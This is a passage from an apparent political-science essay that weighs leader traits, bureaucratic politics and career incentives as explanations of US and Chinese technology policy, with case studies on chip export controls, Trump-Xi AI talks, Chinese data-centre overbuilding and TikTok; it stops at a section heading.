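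The low count for national security fits poorly with Waltz's theory, which is mainly about security. Faveri and Bhasin plausibly attribute the count to many governments putting their military plans in separate documents. Their method would miss a large military AI programme if the government described it only in a defence strategy.

A strategy document is much better evidence of what a government wants to be seen to support than of what it will do. In this kind of coding, one vague sentence about research counts for as much as a national laboratory. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without matching commitments. A government can also act against its own strategy. In July 2025, the Trump administration published an AI plan that called for stronger enforcement of chip export controls, just over a week after Nvidia announced that it expected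 to resume H20 sales to China. Leaders may therefore differ a great deal over budgets, licences and enforcement while publishing very similar strategies.

### American restrictions from Trump to Biden

American policy towards Chinese technology companies is a better test of conduct, because two presidents who disagreed on most issues both had to make costly decisions. In April 2018, the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for seven years. It had found that ZTE broke the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks.

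In May 2019, the department put ZTE's larger rival, Huawei, on the Entity List, which meant suppliers needed a licence to send it American technology. Huawei could still buy many chips made abroad, so in 2020 the department extended the restriction to foreign-made chips produced with American tools or software. TSMC, which made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped supplying it that September. In December 2020 the department also restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

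Biden kept these measures. Trump's officials had started with individual companies, but in October 2022 Biden's administration restricted the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. Like Trump's measures, the new rules also covered chips made abroad with American technology. Biden's administration tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Both administrations were trying to keep important technology out of Chinese hands.

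The structural explanation for tougher US policy toward China is that China was becoming a stronger rival and still depended on technology that the United States could withhold. Support for this policy also went well beyond either president. In 2018, Congress passed a new export control law by large majorities. Jervis concluded that the harder line on China during Trump's first term did not test what a maverick president could do, because much of the bureaucracy, the foreign policy establishment and the Democratic Party agreed with it.

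Trump was sometimes the exception. In May 2018, he announced that he was working with Xi to get ZTE back into business, and in July the Commerce Department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and other conditions. After meeting Xi in June 2019, he said that American companies could sell to Huawei again, though the department granted licences for only some products. These episodes fit Jervis's view that Trump was unusual in how far he treated relations with China as a reflection of his personal relations with Xi. They made little difference to the direction of policy over several years, but Trump's intervention probably decided whether ZTE survived.

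Policy can also keep the same direction while its method changes greatly. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes the October 2022 controls as a paradigm shift. It contrasts a "sliding scale", which lets American companies sell better chips as China's own improve, with Biden's "freeze-in-place" policy, which aimed for as wide a lead as possible. Competition with China gave both Trump and Biden a reason to restrict technology, but it did not determine how wide the lead should be. Rhodium Group also calls Trump's 2025 decision to allow H20 sales a sharp break with Biden's controls, so the evidence for continuity is much stronger before 2025 than after it.

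Even the continuity before 2025 doesn't prove that international competition caused it. Jervis pointed out in 2017 that a permanent bureaucracy and the external environment both push presidents towards continuity, which makes their effects hard to separate. Officials who had long wanted tighter controls could have produced much the same record.

### China's self-reliance before and under Xi

China's leaders wanted to depend less on foreign technology long before Xi took over the Communist Party in November 2012. In March 1986, four senior scientists warned Deng Xiaoping that China risked falling behind as the United States and Europe launched large research programmes. Deng quickly approved what became the 863 Programme, which funded seven fields, including information technology and automation. In 2006, under Hu Jintao, the government published a 15-year science plan that aimed to cut China's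 reliance on foreign technology to below 30%. Its major projects included advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

Xi's government kept the aim and spent far more on it. In 2014 it created a national fund for the chip industry with more than 130 billion yuan, and in 2024 it added a third round of 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Structural pressures were also growing. In 2013, the American contractor Edward Snowden revealed how extensively US intelligence used American technology companies for surveillance, which gave any Chinese leader a reason to distrust those companies' products. The ban on ZTE showed how quickly the United States could cripple a large Chinese company. Rhodium Group argues that the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" the pursuit of self-reliance.

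Rhodium Group also explains why a change in American policy might not reverse this. Strict controls leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips, so they need domestic suppliers. A sliding scale also encourages domestic chipmaking, because better Chinese chips put pressure on the United States to allow sales of better American ones. China therefore has a reason to support its own chipmakers under either policy, and would still have it if someone else led either country.

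The weakness of this argument is that all of China's recent leaders rose through the same party, so leader filtration could explain their shared aim as well as foreign pressure can. It is also hard to say how much of the extra spending was due to Xi. The chip fund came four years before the ban on ZTE, so American restrictions on that scale can't explain why Xi began it. But China was also much richer in 2014 than in 2006 and could afford larger programmes.

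### Trump's talks with Xi about AI

Comparing a leader with his earlier self avoids some of these problems, because the person stays the same. Trump revoked Biden's AI order at the start of his second term and said that the main thing that mattered in the AI race was beating China. He discussed AI guardrails with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, but they signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, American and Chinese officials held talks on AI while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

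Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology. The Chinese government's text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term AI.

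Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump spoke of joint guardrails without giving details. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

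Trump had agreed to talk to China about AI risks, but there is little sign that he had come to share the fears behind the talks. In Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). At the time of the September summit, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Axios found it unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel.

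If Trump's traits are lasting, they were the same in September 2026 as in January 2025, so they can't by themselves explain why he accepted an arrangement he had not sought earlier. Axios suggested one possible change when it described the agreement as an acknowledgement that the two countries are serious competitors. A country with a safe lead has less need of an emergency line to its rival. Prominent figures in technology and politics had also been calling for stricter regulation for weeks, and Bessent had concentrated on creating the channel in his talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. These developments came at about the same time, and Trump's public statements don't show which of them persuaded him.

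Biden's record gives the structural explanation some support. His officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November he and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Trump disagreed about how to regulate AI at home, yet both discussed its dangers with China. The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, and later leaders on both sides kept it. Rivals with dangerous technologies seem to want a way to prevent accidents, whoever leads them.

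Supporters of the personality view can reply that traits affect how a leader responds to new facts. Two presidents could receive the same warning, and one might act at once while the other waited for a disaster. Traits would then explain how much and how soon policy changed, even though the warning prompted the change. Some structural theorists accept part of this. According to Kaarbo, *neoclassical realists* keep Waltz's emphasis on international power but argue that its effects depend on domestic politics and on how leaders perceive their situation. She thinks they have done too little to explain where those perceptions come from.

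Breuning (2022), in *Investigating Leaders*, cites a 2010 study by Yang, which found that leaders who see issues in more complex terms are more willing to change course after negative feedback. She also describes research on three Turkish leaders who served as both prime minister and president. Their traits stayed fairly stable, but as president they focused less on solving problems and more on building relationships. Breuning adds that few studies have used trait profiles to explain what leaders do.

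In Trump's case, the obvious trait to consider is the importance he gives to personal relations with other leaders. It would make him more responsive to a proposal from Xi than to a warning from scientists, and more willing to accept a bilateral agreement than global rules. He did take his main steps on AI risk with China at meetings with Xi. But governments usually save their agreements for summits, so another president might have acted at much the same times. Trump's domestic policy on AI risk would be better evidence of whether he has changed his mind about the technology, because Xi has nothing to offer him there.

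## The view that agencies and advisers decide

Leaders depend on officials for information, workable options and carrying out decisions. Some political scientists therefore think that officials explain more of what governments do than leaders do. The American political scientist Graham Allison developed the best-known version of this view in a study of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. He chose a hard case for his argument, since a government should be most likely to act like a single person when a small group around the president decides under the threat of nuclear war.

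### Allison's models

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) observed that analysts usually explain a country's action as if one rational person had chosen it to achieve a goal. He compared them to people who can see the moves in a chess game but not the players, and who assume that one player is moving the pieces. But several organisations might be moving them by fixed routines, or several players with different aims might be bargaining over each move.

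The *organisational process* model focuses on the routines of large organisations. A leader can choose only among things these organisations have the equipment and training to do, and they also tell the leader what is possible. For example, Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a "surgical" air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Air Force planned a far larger bombardment and told Kennedy that it could not guarantee more than 90% effectiveness in such a strike. It had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that some might be moved before they were hit. The following week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take six days, which made a smaller strike realistic, but by then Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade.

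In Allison's *bureaucratic politics* model, which he later called governmental politics, policy results from bargaining among senior officials. They have different responsibilities and enough power to block each other, so the result may be something none of them intended. The views they take also tend to depend on the posts they hold, or as Allison put it, "where you stand depends on where you sit." In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, for example, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble, while the civilian head of the Air Force praised it.

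These disputes can cause long delays. On 4 October 1962, American officials decided to send a spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected there were missiles. The State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the Air Force and the CIA argued about whose pilot should fly. The successful flight took place ten days after the decision.

Allison called personality the "hard core" of bureaucratic politics, but he meant the personalities of everyone involved, of whom the president is only the most powerful. The model is therefore difficult to use for forecasting, because an analyst would need information on a dozen people and how they get on. Saunders (2021), in *Elites in the Making and Breaking of Foreign Policy*, cites a critique by Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond, who found the approach too complex and thought it neglected the hierarchy within the executive branch.

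### Officials' posts and their opinions

The claim that officials' posts determine their policy positions has not held up well. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972) points out that Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, took a much more peaceful position than the military in the Cuban missile crisis. In 1966 and 1967, the defence secretary advocated diplomacy over Vietnam while the secretary of state defended the military's prerogatives.

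*Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) tested the claim on 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises. Schub used automated analysis and human coding to measure what advisers talked about, how certain they sounded and how aggressive a policy they supported. Diplomats were as likely as defence officials to support the more aggressive option. But State Department officials talked much more about an adversary's politics and expressed more uncertainty, partly because politics is harder to observe than troops and weapons.

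A president who stops listening to a department therefore loses a type of information, whichever policy that department prefers. Schub thinks this helps explain why George W. Bush misjudged how Iraqis would receive American troops in 2003. Schub's results come from military crises, so they don't rule out a stronger link between advisers' posts and their opinions in slower trade disputes, where a department may have an industry to protect.

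### Elites outside the president's office

Saunders's earlier work was about presidents' own beliefs, but she has since written about the *elites* around them, the small number of people with power or expertise in foreign policy. Stanford FSI's *The Insiders' Game* (2024) summarises her book of the same name, which argues that elites are the main constraint on decisions about war and peace, and the public a much weaker one. Most voters are busy and rely on people they trust to tell them when something has gone wrong. When a general or senator objects publicly, a president can therefore lose far more support than one would expect from the objection alone.

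Presidents know this and bargain for elites' support. In Democracy Paradox's *The Last Episode* (2024), Saunders described how Bush won congressional approval for the Iraq war in 2002. Several leading Democrats wanted a deal that would limit what he could do. Dick Gephardt, a Democrat who had opposed the Gulf War of 1991 and was planning to run for president, undercut them by making his own agreement with Bush. Elites can therefore help a president's policy as well as hinder it, and Saunders stresses that they often fail to get what they want even when they feel strongly.

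She also thinks that Congress has become a weaker check as its members have lost expertise and become more partisan. In chip policy, members of Congress can criticise a sale or hold hearings, but they can't refuse a licence. Stopping a determined president would usually take a new law and the votes to override a veto. The officials who handle licences and draft rules have more direct influence than members of Congress do.

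### How the United States decides on a chip licence

American law gives the president the power to control exports, and the commerce secretary exercises most of it on the president's behalf. Bill Clinton's 1995 executive order sets out how BIS and the other departments review a licence application, and how long each step may take.

| Step | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
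| First check, then referral to the other departments | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendation to approve or refuse | State, Defense and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, from the Commerce Department | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide | 85 |
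| President | The president | 5 to appeal, no deadline to decide | 90 |

Most applications never get past the second step, because the committees meet only when the departments disagree. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, can appeal, so career staff who think a sale is dangerous must persuade a political appointee to do so.

The 90-day limit is weaker than it looks, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, while officials check the buyer abroad, and while they wait for assurances from a foreign government. State, Defense and Energy can't block a sale by ignoring the application, since a department that stays silent for 30 days counts as having no objection. BIS issues the licence, so it can block a sale by not acting. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, reported in 2025 that approvals had almost stopped and that tens of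 thousands of applications were waiting. Congress has exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review, so a company has little chance of forcing an answer.

### How it writes a chip rule

A new rule has no fixed timetable, but it usually goes through these stages:

1. The White House or BIS decides that it wants a rule. Staff of the National Security Council (NSC) often coordinate the work.
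2. BIS drafts the text, including the technical limits that determine which chips need a licence.
3. State, Defense and Energy comment on the draft. The NSC takes disagreements to meetings of increasingly senior officials, up to the cabinet secretaries and finally the president.
4. The White House budget office reviews the rule if it is a significant one.
5. BIS publishes the rule. It can take effect immediately, because Congress does not require BIS to ask for public comments first.

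The technical limits are important even though they appear in an annex. The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high processing power with a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same processing power as its restricted A100 chip but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second. The official who set the transfer rate threshold had unintentionally decided which chips China could buy for the next year.

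Any department can slow a rule by disputing such a number or withholding agreement to the draft. Officials can also argue for waiting until allies are ready to adopt similar controls. Blocking a relaxation is often easier than blocking a new restriction. The committee that manages the Entity List can add a company by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove one, so a single department can hold up a removal.

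A president who takes an interest can override all of this. The president can order a rule at the start, settle a dispute partway through, or tell the commerce secretary how to handle a particular licence and dismiss a secretary who refuses. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by writing directly to a company, without publishing a rule. The president can also turn to departments outside the usual ones. The Treasury helped write the November 2026 rule, although it has no regular vote on chip licences.

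### The origin of the October 2022 controls

The strongest evidence that advisers influence AI policy comes from the controls the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022. The Wire China interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials about the controls and what followed.

Much of the thinking took place before Biden took office. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan were among the researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, who had called on the United States and its allies to tighten control over the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. A commission on AI that Congress had set up also recommended export controls on China in 2021. Chris McGuire, who led research there, recalled that the group had noticed a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that Trump's measures against Huawei had shown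 that the government had the legal tools to use it.

By 2021 all four were working for Biden, at the NSC or the White House science office. Work on controls for chipmaking equipment had begun during the presidential transition, with support from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The group extended the plan to AI chips and to chips made abroad with American technology. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the policy who got Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate. A former Commerce official said they had stretched existing law "as far as it could go."

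Biden was also involved. Four people recalled him telling his team to "go for the jugular" in competing with China generally. He was more cautious about the chip controls, urging officials to "use a scalpel" and keep them narrow. He approved the controls by early 2022, but they came out months later. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly, and Nvidia was about to start full production of a much more powerful chip, the H100. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August added to the urgency.

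Biden's instructions would have fitted several policies, including narrower ones such as limits on sales to the Chinese military or on equipment alone. The controls he approved covered advanced AI chips for all of China, and some analysts compared them to an act of war. The target, legal method and technical detail seem to have come mainly from his staff, while Biden and the rivalry with China better explain the general direction. This account depends on the memories of participants, who may overrate their own importance or repeat a president's more memorable remarks.

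A dispute the following year is closer to Allison's picture. Commerce, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800. The other three departments and the White House refused, and the revised rule of October 2023 banned the A800 itself. Commerce is a trade department, so its defense of sales fits Allison's saying about posts. But Raimondo also supported extending the controls to more places and pressed allies hard to match them, so her post explains only part of her position.

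### Leaders choose their advisers

Krasner's main objection to Allison is that the president "chooses most of the important players and sets the rules." Senior officials owe their jobs to the president, usually share the president's values to some extent, and lose their jobs if they disagree too much. The president also decides whom to listen to. Kennedy relied heavily on his brother Robert during the missile crisis, although Robert, as attorney general, had no official claim to a role in it. When Kennedy's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site after the loss of an American plane, he overruled them.

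On this view, adviser influence can itself be a leader effect. Imagine that the national security adviser settles chip policy and the president has no opinion on it. The government adopts controls 90% of the time under an adviser who supports them, and 30% of the time under one who doesn't. One candidate for president has an 80% chance of appointing a supporter and the other has a 40% chance. Then

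- chance of controls under the first candidate = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%
- chance of controls under the second candidate = 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%

The choice of adviser changes the chance of controls by 60 percentage points, while the choice of leader changes it by 24. Allison's and Krasner's arguments would both have some support, but a forecaster would learn more from knowing who was appointed adviser than from knowing who won the election.

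How much of an adviser's influence can be attributed to the leader depends on how alike the two are, and American presidents have not appointed only people like themselves. Between 1947 and 1988, officials' hawkishness, as estimated from their biographies, varied more than five times as much within administrations as between them. Presidents need experienced people and allies in the party, and some like to hear disagreement. Even under the same president, meetings in which hawkish advisers spoke more tended to produce tougher decisions towards adversaries.

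Presidents fill thousands of posts and can't know most of the people they appoint. Biden chose Sullivan, who had worked for him before, but he probably didn't pick the experts from CSET one by one. A different Democrat might have hired the same people, or might not have, for reasons unrelated to China.

Krasner also argues that agencies sometimes make policy by themselves, but only when the president isn't interested, and that what interests a president depends on the president's values. Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, similarly relates officials' influence to how centralised decisions are and how leaders select the officials. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Advisors*, add that leaders depend on advisers for information but design the process that limits the advisers' influence. A leader who dislikes the process can therefore dismantle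 it.

### The loss of expert staff in 2025

Trump's second administration did much of this in its first months. In April 2025 he dismissed David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology, after meeting the far-right activist Laura Loomer. He had appointed Feith only months earlier. On 1 May he removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and Waltz's deputy. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that dozens of career staff also left and that some senior directors had no staff remaining. The NSC later closed its technology directorate, which had been central to Biden's chip controls, and replaced it with a supply chain team.

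Other agencies lost experts too. The State Department closed its office for emerging technology in July. According to The Wire China, BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences, and the head of BIS had limited access to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The administration drafted its May restrictions on exports of chip-design software to China without BIS staff. It lifted them in July, after China agreed to resume some sales of rare earths.

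Some officials told The Wire China that these losses had left technology policy towards China "at the whim of the president." They attributed Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China to an empty policy process rather than to a new strategy. Nvidia's Jensen Huang could take his case directly to Trump, and fewer people were left to argue against it.

That is plausible, but the reporting can't show that the loss of staff caused the decision. Many of the officials interviewed had served under Biden or lost influence under Trump, so they had reasons to regret the change. Trump had also overruled the Commerce Department on ZTE in 2018, when the NSC still had its experts. And he may have accepted the losses because he didn't want the policy those experts had been hired to carry out. In that case, his preferences would explain both the weak agencies and the H20 decision.

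There was a respectable argument for a smaller NSC. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, wrote in an article that it had too many "holdovers" from earlier administrations who were trying to direct policy. He proposed a policy staff of 60, the number he said Dwight Eisenhower had employed, compared with about 110 at the end of Trump's first term. *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (Bowman and Ordoñez, 2025) reported a former NSC official's view that the article had helped prompt the cuts. The administration later changed its mind to some extent. *Trump Administration Restaffs National Security Council After Cutting Its Size* (Sullivan, Lai and Drozdiak, 2025) reported that it was hiring again later that year.

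Advisers also continued to matter. A former State Department official said that decisions on AI had become concentrated in a few people, especially Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI. Sacks publicly called for an end to Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the Commerce Department announced the rule's withdrawal five days later. But he and Lutnick seemed to disagree about how many advanced chips China could make. Lutnick told Congress that China would make only about 200,000 that year, far fewer than it needed, while Sacks mocked the assumption that China couldn't make enough to export. Settling such questions is part of the job of technical staff, and Schub's findings suggest that a president who hears from fewer agencies will get less information as well as less opposition.

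When agencies lose experts, a president gains more freedom to relax controls than to build them. Allowing a sale or cancelling a rule takes few staff, but a new system of controls needs people who can set technical limits, track smuggling and negotiate with allies. Trump's July 2025 AI plan recommended new restrictions on components for chipmaking equipment, and officials blamed the loss of expertise for the slow progress on policies like these.

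The effect may also outlast the president. In the mathematical model in *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020), officials who care about policy lose motivation when the president centralises decisions. Moderates are the most likely to resign, while some officials with more extreme views stay and wait for the next president. The model doesn't cover dismissals, which accounted for some of the losses in 2025 and have continued. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) describes the removal of two more BIS officials in January 2026, from an office that deals with risky foreign technology in the United States. Biden's team could write its controls within two years partly because experts were ready to join the government. A later president who wanted to do the same might have to find and train experts first.

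## The view that career incentives decide

Presidents and officials also have careers to protect. If almost any ambitious person in a post would make the same decision for the same reward, a forecaster should study what the post rewards and can mostly ignore who holds it. The incentive view therefore competes with the trait view, even though both focus on the leader.

The incentive view assumes one thing about leaders' personalities, that they want to stay in office or rise higher. This assumption is usually safe, because people without much ambition rarely get through the long contest for high office.

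### Selectorate theory

The best-known theory of this kind starts with the people who can remove a leader. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, distinguish two groups. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest group within it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. An American president needs tens of millions of voters, while a dictator may need only a few hundred officers and officials.

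Leaders always have rivals. One of the theory's creators explained in Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* that leaders therefore have to reward their coalition just enough to stop its members from defecting. The rewards can be private goods, such as contracts and well-paid jobs, which go only to supporters, or public goods, such as national defence, which benefit everyone.

The size of the coalition determines which is cheaper. Suppose a leader could spend $100 million on a programme worth $50 to every citizen, or divide the money among supporters:

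private payment per supporter = $100 million ÷ size of winning coalition

With a coalition of 1,000, each supporter would get $100,000 and much prefer the payment. With a coalition of 10 million, each would get $10 and prefer the programme. The size of the selectorate also affects loyalty. If a rival would choose 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of one million, each current supporter has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping a place, which is a good reason to stick with even an incompetent leader.

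The theory is better at predicting who will benefit from a policy than what the policy will be. Granting a chip export licence is a private good for the company that sells the chips, while refusing one may be a public good if that makes the country safer. American presidents with winning coalitions of similar size have both granted and refused these licences.

### Promotion tournaments in China

The careers of Chinese mayors and provincial governors depend on their superiors in the Communist Party rather than on competitive elections. Those superiors are in effect their winning coalition. According to the *promotion-tournament* account, superiors compare officials of the same rank by the economic growth in their areas and promote the most successful. Any official who wants promotion would then have a reason to pursue growth.

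The main study, *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), examined what happened to China's top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders whose provincial economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's tenure mattered more than growth in a single year, which suggests that superiors judged leaders on their whole record.

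Wiebe, in *Essays in Chinese political economy*, challenged this account with data on prefectures, the level below provinces, where he found no link between growth and promotion. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021) describes his attempts to reproduce earlier studies that had reported a link. His result doesn't directly contradict Li and Zhou's, because superiors may judge governors and mayors differently, but it is a serious problem for anyone who applies the tournament account to all Chinese officials.

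Connections complicate the account further. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found in *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China* that between 1993 and 2009, economic growth was more strongly correlated with promotion for provincial leaders who had previously worked with top politicians. An official without such connections would have less to gain from growth. A well-connected official might also get more money from Beijing, which would raise growth and make the official look more capable.

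Even a weak link between growth and promotion could influence officials' behaviour, because they act on what they believe their superiors want. A large building project is also easier to show a superior than a gradual improvement in local schools.

### The local rush to build data centres

AI gave local officials a new kind of project to show. In 2021 the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a strategy to put data centres in western provinces with cheap energy to serve customers in the east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* argues that officials in poorer provinces saw a chance to attract investment, raise regional GDP and improve their political standing. They offered subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. Officials in Shaanxi did more than follow instructions. The province was not among the planned hubs, but it built 22 large data centres and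 three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one.

State spending on these centres rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to a Reuters review of procurement documents (Malay Mail, 2025). Four sources told Reuters that the centres were using only about 20% to 30% of their capacity. Local governments and investors had cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. TechSpot reported that the monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, and that some operators would rather leave their centres idle than run them at a loss.

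Guizhou, in the south-west, shows how officials could gain even when residents gained little. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over a decade, but its wage growth was the second-lowest in China, according to researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). Some residents were pleased with the new roads and jobs. The province also has one of the country's heaviest debt burdens. If superiors reward GDP growth, this record helps an ambitious official, who may have moved on before the debts fall due.

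Idle data centres don't prove that officials were thinking of their careers, since private investors overbuilt too. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects between late 2023 and early 2024. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* attributes much of the later glut to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose cheaper models reduced demand for computing power. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND quoted in TechSpot, largely blames inexperienced companies and local governments for following a trend.

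Local governments had already made similar bets on chip factories. Caixin (2021) reported that Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) started work in Wuhan in early 2018, with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan. Local authorities predicted 50,000 jobs and annual output of 60 billion yuan. A district government put up the first 200 million yuan, but the company's private owner never paid in the 1.8 billion it had promised. HSMC held a ceremony for its first advanced chipmaking machine, then used it as security for a bank loan of more than 500 million yuan.

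The city took over the project in December 2020, and a few months later HSMC asked its remaining staff to resign. *China's semiconductors* (South China Morning Post, 2021) found that the company had not made any chips. The executives behind the project had disappeared, so Wuhan's officials may have been deceived as well as ambitious. But the forecasts of jobs and output were useful to the officials as soon as they announced the project, years before anyone could check whether the factory worked.

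In July 2025, Xi Jinping publicly criticised this pattern at a meeting on urban development. He said local governments always proposed the same few things, and named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025). He also warned against officials who invest hastily and leave when the debts appear. The state planning agency had already tightened its checks on new data centres and banned local governments from taking part in small ones.

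A year later, towns and counties were still competing for data centres. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a plan by Shatian, a small coastal town, for a computing park costing 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion). Caixin's *For China's Local Governments, AI Won't Replace Real Estate* (2026) reports that local governments were also using subsidies and special bonds to build computing centres, which they hoped would replace income lost in the property slump. Officials who need revenue have a reason to build even if doing so won't help them get promoted.

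Xi's question therefore seems to have had less effect on local officials than the rewards for building, at least in its first year. The comparison is imperfect because his government was still promoting AI, so officials could reasonably conclude that he objected to waste and not to their projects. Some of the building may also turn out better than it looked in 2025. In November 2026 a Tencent executive said demand for computing power was growing three times as fast as supply, while another executive said there was both a surplus and a shortage (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)).

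### Trump's change of mind about TikTok

Many local officials in China made the same choice, while Trump made two different choices about TikTok, the video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. Most of the dates in the table come from Caixin's *TIKTOK TIMELINE* (2025) and Bernard's *A TikTok Ban Timeline* (2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 August 2020 | Trump orders a ban on national security grounds |
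| 14 August 2020 | Trump orders ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business |
| 27 September 2020 | A federal court suspends the ban |
| 9 June 2021 | Biden withdraws Trump's ban |
| 24 April 2024 | Biden signs a law that requires a sale by 19 January 2025 or a ban |
| June 2024 | Trump, a candidate again, promises to save TikTok |
| 17 January 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds the law |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump orders the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days |
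| 25 September 2025 | After several extensions, Trump approves the outline of a sale |
| 22 January 2026 | An American-led joint venture takes over TikTok's US business |
| 11 August 2026 | The White House lets federal employees use TikTok on government devices again |

Elections are a good explanation for Trump's change of position in 2024. In Pew Research Center surveys, support for a TikTok ban fell from 50% of American adults in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024, and PolitiFact notes that Trump's shift mirrored the public's. He joined the app during the campaign and later credited it with helping him among young voters. But he kept protecting it after he won, when the Constitution barred him from another term. He may still have cared about his party's results in the 2026 midterms, though that is a weaker motive than his own election.

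The donor explanation centres on Jeff Yass, a Republican donor whose trading firm, Susquehanna, owned about 15% of ByteDance. Trump met him at a donors' event shortly before opposing a TikTok ban in March 2024. Trump said Yass had not mentioned TikTok. Yass gave $16 million to a pro-Trump political committee in 2025, after Trump had already changed his position. Existing ByteDance investors kept about 30% of the new American company, but almost any deal that avoided a ban would have protected their investment. The timing makes donor influence plausible, but it does not show that Trump would have acted differently if Yass had owned no shares.

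Personal explanations account better for how Trump acted than for why he changed his mind. In March 2025 he told reporters that several groups wanted to buy TikTok and that the choice was "up to me", according to Axios' *TikTok ban timeline* (2025). In September 2020 he had endorsed a deal in which the software company Oracle and the retailer Walmart would take stakes in TikTok, and Oracle was also one of the main buyers in 2026. Trump seems to have liked a deal that he could broker in both terms, so the change was smaller than "ban" and "save" suggest. Grudges may also have influenced him. In 2020, TikTok users claimed to have helped leave seats empty at one of his rallies by reserving tickets they didn't use, and in 2024 he argued that a ban would help Facebook, which he called an enemy of the people.

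The electoral explanation fits the timing best, because public opinion and Trump's need for young voters changed between the two decisions, while he liked making deals throughout. His traits better explain why he suspended a law that Congress had passed by large majorities. Many politicians would have promised to save a popular app, but fewer would have told the attorney general to ignore the deadline for so long.

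### Does research spending win approval?

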